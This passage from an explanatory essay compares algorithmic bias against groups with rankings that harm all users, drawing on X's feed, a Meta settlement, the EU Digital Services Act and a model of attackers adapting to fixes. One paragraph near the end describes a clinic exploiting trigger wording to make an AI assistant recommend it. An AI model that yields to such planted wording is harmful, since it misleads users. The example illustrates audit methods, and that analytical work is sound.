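X's feed seems to have had both faults. When Epstein and colleagues repeated their study, they found misaligned values only among Democrats (a correlation of −0.199, compared with 0.037 for Republicans). Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, an article by members of the research team, reports that the misalignment was more than four times as great for Democrats. A ratio is an unreliable way to compare the parties, because the Republican correlation in the replication was slightly positive, which leaves no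 sensible ratio. The difference between the two correlations, 0.236, is easier to interpret.

If the parties had equal numbers of users, the average correlation would be −0.081. An investigator who reported only this average would understate the problem for Democrats and wrongly suggest that Republicans shared it. Reporting only the gap would be no better, because correlations of 0.1 and 0.336 would produce the same gap even though the ranking would then favour both groups' values.

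X could close the gap by making Republicans' feeds equally misaligned, but that would help nobody. If replies are the cause, giving them less weight could help Democrats without making Republicans' feeds worse. Epstein told 404 Media that he doesn't know why the parties differ. There may be more right-wing posts on X, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

In either case, X could apply the same formula to everyone and still serve one party worse. Whether that is unfair is debatable, because Democrats who argue more choose to argue but don't choose to see more of what they argue with. Federal laws against discrimination in housing and jobs wouldn't help them, because those laws don't protect party membership.

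### Evidence, reversibility and law

| | Working against users | Algorithmic bias |
|---|---|---|
| Who is harmed | Anyone who sees the ranking, possibly everyone | Members of a group, including applicants or sellers who never see the ranking |
| Baseline needed | Another ranking for the same users | Another group under the same ranking |
| Strength of evidence | Good for effects on use, mixed for effects on wellbeing | Good for skewed delivery of test ads, weaker for jobs and homes lost |
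| Reversibility | The feed is easy to change, but new opinions and follows may remain | Delivery is easy to change, but a missed job or home is gone |
| Who benefits | Often the owner, advertisers or outside manipulators | Sometimes the favoured group or the owner, sometimes nobody |
| Main law, United States | Consumer protection and negligence | Civil rights laws on housing, jobs and credit |
| Main law, European Union | Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act | The same articles, plus equality law |

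The evidence on whether these effects can be reversed is weaker than some accounts suggest. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press release about the experiment that switched X's ranking on and off, says the effects persist after users return to a newest-first feed. That is an inference, because no participant switched the ranking on and then off again.

American civil rights laws name the groups they protect and the areas they cover, so a plaintiff knows roughly what to prove. No comparable law forbids a ranking from serving all its users badly. The 29 states that settled with Meta in August 2026 therefore relied on consumer protection laws and a federal law on children's privacy, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States*. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. The settlement lets any teenager choose a newest-first feed of posts from people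 they are connected with, without anyone having to show that the ranking harms one group more than another.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers both kinds of harm. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the serious risks their services create, both at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include discrimination and harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, as well as harm to elections, public health and children. Companies must consider how severe and likely each risk is, and how their recommendation and advertising systems contribute to it.

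Article 34 doesn't explain how to compare a severe risk to a few people with a mild risk to everyone. The owner of System A could truthfully report finding no difference between groups, and a hurried reader might take this as good news. An assessment would be more useful if it gave the total loss, the loss for each group and the largest individual losses. Article 34 also covers only certain platforms, which don't include companies that sell screening software to employers.

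### Which harm deserves attention first

The evidence for bias has the advantage that an investigator can count who saw an ad without deciding what is good for those people. Researchers can also repeat the method elsewhere, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) did with education ads, which the settlement doesn't cover. However, the paper notes that the platform gives outside auditors only summary reports about who saw an ad. A skewed audience also shows only unequal exposure, not how many people missed a job they would have got.

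Bias also often affects people with little power to avoid it. A user who dislikes her feed can leave, though she may lose contact with friends. A job applicant usually can't choose the employer's software and may never learn why he was rejected. This is a good reason to test for bias first when a job or a home is at stake, even if the bias affects few people.

However, a test for bias can't detect a harm that everyone shares, like the one in System A. It also compares only the groups an investigator thinks to check. In System C, the victims might all be people who find it hard to stop gambling, and a comparison by race, sex and age would miss them. These harms can also affect a huge number of people, since the largest feeds have hundreds of millions of users.

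The owner's incentives to fix the two kinds of harm also differ. An owner may gladly correct a bias that earns it nothing, as when a shop's search engine understands one dialect badly. It will be slower to give up a ranking that wastes everybody's time if that time brings in advertising money, so a shared harm may last longer without outside pressure. But bias can be profitable too, since the predictions that skewed Facebook's ads also helped it sell clicks.

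For feeds, an investigator can often avoid the choice by measuring both in one field experiment. The experiment gives the average effect of the ranking, and researchers can then calculate the effect for each group. The margin of error for a group that makes up a tenth of the sample is about three times as wide as for the whole sample, so researchers who suspect that a small group suffers most should recruit extra members of it from the start.

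### How an attacker changes the forecast

A biased model doesn't try to escape a correction, but someone who profits from manipulating a ranking may. The same measured harm can therefore lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a bias and a fake-review campaign each waste 100 hours of users' time a month, and a fix for each removes 80 percent of the harm at first. The bias stays at its new level. The sellers behind the fake reviews learn to evade the filter and recover half of their remaining lost ground every month, so in month n the harm is

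100 − 80 × (½)ⁿ⁻¹ hours.

| Month after the fix | Hours lost to bias | Hours lost to fake reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | 20 | 80 |
| 4 | 20 | 90 |
| 5 | 20 | 95 |
| 6 | 20 | 97.5 |
| Total | 120 | 442.5 |

Without a fix, each problem would have wasted 600 hours over the six months. The fixes look equally good after one month, but over all six, correcting the bias saves 480 hours and the filter saves only 157.5. If the shop could restore the filter to full strength every two months, the time wasted by fake reviews would fall to 240 hours. So a forecast of the harm from an attack has to include how quickly each side responds, as well as how much harm the attack does today.

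Attackers also make rare flaws more important. Suppose one question in 10,000 leads an AI assistant to recommend a bad clinic. An investigator who tries 1,000 random questions has a 90 percent chance of missing the flaw, and ordinary users will seldom run into it either. But a clinic that discovers wording that triggers the flaw can put it in a link and get thousands of people to send it to the assistant. A random sample gives a fair estimate of harm from a bias but can underestimate harm from an attacker, who can choose the cases in which the system does worst. Article 34 accordingly requires companies to consider how deliberate manipulation and automated accounts affect the risks they assess.

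Bias can also change when a company retrains its model or advertisers change their bids, so passing one test isn't enough. The bias itself doesn't adapt, but a company can change its behavior to meet a target. A company that wanted to satisfy Meta's settlement with as little effort as possible could concentrate on small ads or show the same ad repeatedly to the same few people. Independent tests with ordinary ads, like those that Imana and colleagues ran, are harder to prepare for than a figure the company calculates from its own records.
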